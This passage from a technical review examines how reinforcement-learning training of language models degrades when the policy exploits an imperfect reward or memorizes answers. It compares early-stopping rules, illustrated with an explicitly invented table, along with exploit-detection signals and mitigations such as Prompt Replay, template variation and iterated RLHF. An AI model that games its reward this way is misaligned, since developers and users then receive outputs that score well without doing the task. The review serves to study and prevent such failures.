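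A real decline may be temporary too. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists four patterns that can occur as selection against an imperfect reward gets stronger: steady improvement, a rise and fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by recovery. These patterns come from selecting among sampled answers, but if a decline followed by recovery occurred in training, EvalStop would end the run before the recovery. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test is to apply the rule to records of real runs.

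### A stopping rule with a noise threshold

A developer can avoid reacting to small declines by setting the threshold from the standard error. One usable rule is:

1. Before training, set aside 500 held-out prompts for monitoring and a separate final set. Fix the scorer and the sampling method, and score the untrained model.
2. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint and measure its independent reward on the 500 prompts.
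3. If the score is the highest so far, mark the checkpoint as the best and set a counter to zero.
4. Otherwise, compare the new checkpoint with the best one, prompt by prompt. If it is more than two paired standard errors worse, add one to the counter. If not, set the counter to zero.
5. Stop when the counter reaches two, or after six evaluations in a row without a new best score.
6. Return to the best checkpoint and test it once on the final set.

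The limit of six evaluations is needed because memorization may leave independent reward flat instead of lowering it. Monitoring adds little sampling. At 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, 50 steps produce 51,200 answers, and one evaluation adds 500. Scoring those 500 answers may be a much bigger concern than sampling them, especially if people do the scoring.

To apply the rule to an invented series, suppose that 50 of the 500 prompts switch between right and wrong in each comparison with the best checkpoint. The paired standard error is then √50/500, or about 1.4 percentage points, and the threshold is 2.8 points.

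| Step | Training reward, pool | Training reward, held-out | Independent reward, held-out | Points below best | Counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.400 | – | 0 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.520 | – | 0 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.590 | – | 0 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.634 | – | 0 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.650 (best) | – | 0 |
| 250 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.642 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.618 | 3.2 | 1 |
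| 350 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.594 | 5.6 | 2: stop |
| 400, if training continued | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.570 | 8.0 | – |

The rule stops at step 350 and returns to step 200. It does not count the decline at step 250, which amounts to only four prompts. EvalStop would count that decline and stop at step 300. Both rules return to the same checkpoint, so here the threshold adds 50 training steps in exchange for fewer false alarms.

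Ghosh and colleagues' rule, with a 50-step window and a threshold of 0.05, would stop training at step 400, whether training reward is measured on the pool or on held-out prompts. A developer who kept the policy from that step would lose eight points of independent reward.

Both declines in the example are measured against the same highest score, which is probably a little too high by luck, so the second decline isn't fully independent evidence. Sampling new answers from the best checkpoint before stopping would reduce this bias.

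The number of prompts matters more. With 100 monitoring prompts and the same 10% changing, the threshold would be 6.3 points, so the rule would miss the decline at step 350. Verma mentions an evaluation in which the ranking changed after the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

### Stopping without trusted labels

Without the independent scores, the developer in the example would see only two rising columns. A healthy run could produce the same numbers, so no rule based only on those columns can find the peak.

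The reward model's internal representation of each answer may provide a warning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They then measure how far each new answer lies from the starting model's answers:

$$D^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

In this formula, z is the list of numbers that represents the answer inside the reward model, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers for the starting model's answers. If the starting model's numbers follow a bell curve, the method can calculate the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed, and it flags the answer if that probability is below, for example, 1%. A rising share of flagged answers suggests reward exploitation, and Miao and colleagues propose using it to decide when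 to stop training early. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers that exploited the reward model had unusually large distances.

However, the signal measures how unusual an answer is, not how bad. It might flag an excellent answer that the starting model would never have written, or miss an exploit that the starting model already used often. Lyu and colleagues' experiments suggest that common exploits are the most likely to take over.

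Disagreement between reward models is another possible signal, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes earlier work in which estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. One suggested reason is that the reward models all came from the same language model, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

A developer can also collect trusted labels after training, by saving checkpoints and paying people to grade answers from five of them on the same 200 prompts. These 1,000 grades would probably reveal a ten-point fall between checkpoints, but not a three-point one. If the reward has known flaws, an early checkpoint is the safer choice until someone grades the answers.

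### Matching the change to the failure

A developer who wants to train for longer should first find out what is limiting the run. A wide prompt gap is a reason to change the prompts or how often they are reused, and a wide reward gap is a reason to improve the reward.

| Change | Can help with | Doesn't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Replay: bring back prompts of medium difficulty | Rollouts that provide no training signal | Memorization or a flawed reward |
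| Prompt augmentation: vary the instructions around each problem | Overfitting to one template, and unstable training | A flawed reward |
| Composition: combine existing problems | A pool that the model has mostly solved | Wrong answer keys |
| Iterated RLHF: retrain the reward model | Exploitation of an outdated reward model | Memorized answers |

Methods from earlier experiments can be divided the same way. Choosing the prompt order, as Deng and colleagues did, can delay exploitation, and Pre-PPO avoids many prompts on which the policy already exploits the reward, but neither removes the flaw. Debate training improves the judge's verdicts. Bayesian Boundary Gating preserves variety by dropping problems that the model already solves often.

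### Prompt Replay

Baroian and Berger designed Prompt Replay to use fewer rollouts on prompts that provide no training signal. The strength of a prompt's signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of its answers that are correct, so it is highest when half are correct. After each step, the method puts prompts with a success rate between 25% and 75% into a buffer, which means four to 12 correct answers with 16 rollouts per prompt.

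Up to three-quarters of each later batch comes from the buffer, starting with the prompts whose success rates are closest to 50%. The rest comes from the ordinary pool. After entering the buffer, a prompt must wait at least ten steps before it returns, and the current policy then writes new answers to it. The prompt stays in the buffer only if its success rate, checked again after each return, is still between 25% and 75%. After 15 returns, it leaves the buffer but can still appear through ordinary sampling.

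These settings can concentrate training on a small part of the pool. Up to 24 of the 32 prompts in a batch can come from the buffer. With ten steps between a prompt's appearances, 264 prompts would be enough to fill those places in every batch, while the smaller of the two training pools has about 13,000 prompts.

Baroian and Berger tested Llama-3.2-3B on the smaller pool and Qwen3-8B on both. Replay reduced the number of prompts that produced only wrong answers, and accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose faster at first. Later, the runs with replay levelled off and ordinary training caught up. In the two experiments where ordinary training continued for longer, it levelled off about two points higher than replay. The researchers suspect they reused prompts too aggressively, but they didn't test gentler settings on these models.

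Baroian and Berger had tested waits of two, five, ten and 20 steps on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and found similar results. They then trained that model on the same 32 prompts at every step, and it did at least as well as a model trained on all 13,000. They treated these comparisons as invalid because Qwen2.5 models can improve on mathematics tests even with random rewards. They also ran each configuration only once.

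No experiment tested Prompt Replay with a faulty reward, but the method could make exploitation start sooner. A prompt on which an exploit succeeds half the time would get the highest priority in the buffer. Training could then reuse it up to 15 times, as long as its success rate stayed between 25% and 75%, and each reuse could reinforce the exploit.

### Rewording and combining problems

In *PrAg-PO*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept a fixed pool of 8,523 mathematics problems but varied the instructions around them. One template requires reasoning inside special tags, another includes an instruction to check the work, and others leave the format open. Each time a problem returns, the method picks a template at random from a set of 13, or 35 for one of the models. All eight rollouts in a group use the same template, so GRPO still compares responses to the same instructions. If the template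 requires a format, a small program adds a reward for following it.

GRPO-type runs with a single template collapsed after about 400 to 1,500 steps, while runs with varied templates continued past 2,000. The table gives the percentage of all test questions that each model's best checkpoint answered correctly. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that removes the KL penalty and lets the probability of rewarded tokens rise further in each update.

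| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Varied templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

Lu and colleagues chose the best checkpoints by their scores on the test benchmarks. A longer run has more checkpoints to choose from, so luck may explain part of the smaller gains.

When the researchers removed the format rewards, the Qwen2.5-Math model largely ignored the varied instructions and collapsed at about step 1,500. So the benefit seems to require the model to respond in different formats, not just read different instructions.

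The experiment also doesn't show that varied templates prevent memorized answers. The best Qwen2.5-Math checkpoint came from step 2,480. If each step used a full batch of 128 problems, each problem and its correct answer would have appeared about 37 times by then, even though the 13 templates would have kept each exact combination of problem and template to about three appearances. The paper doesn't compare training reward on the pool with training reward on held-out problems, and it warns that runs may still collapse eventually.

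Combining problems changes the answer as well as the wording. Xu and colleagues combine problems from a fixed pool into new ones, which makes harder problems out of those the model always solves. This improved reasoning in models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and gradually increasing the number of problems in each combination improved it further. However, errors in the answer key would accumulate. If 2% of the original answers were wrong, about 4% of new problems that depended on two of those answers would have a wrong answer.

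A third approach changes the policy's starting point. *RLoop* (2025) alternates reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on successful answers, and starts each new round from the fine-tuned policy. It reports better results than ordinary reinforcement learning, particularly on Pass@k. All these methods rely on the existing scorer to determine which answers count as good.

### Retraining the reward model

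In *iterated RLHF*, developers collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. The reward model can then learn to give low scores to the exploits the policy has found.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process, mostly with eight random seeds per method. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied preferences between answers in place of human judges. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on these preferences, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps.

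In the first round, independent reward fell below zero at KL distances above about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive independent reward even at large distances. Training the reward model on the preferences from all four rounds worked best, but using only the newest 1,000 also clearly beat the first round. The first round also used 1,000 preferences, so collecting them on recent answers must have helped by itself. The experiment didn't include 4,000 preferences on the original model's answers, so it can't show how much of the extra benefit from pooling came from recent answers and how much from having four times as much data.

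Restarting the policy from the original model each round was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, average independent reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A better reward model may not fix a policy that already depends on exploits, perhaps because the policy's answers have become too uniform for it to find alternatives. Stopping each round early therefore matters even if the developer plans to retrain the reward model.

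Improvements became smaller after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* instead proposes adapting the reward model continuously during training, using the policy's internal states. Neither approach stops memorization, because a memorized answer can be correct and rightly rewarded.
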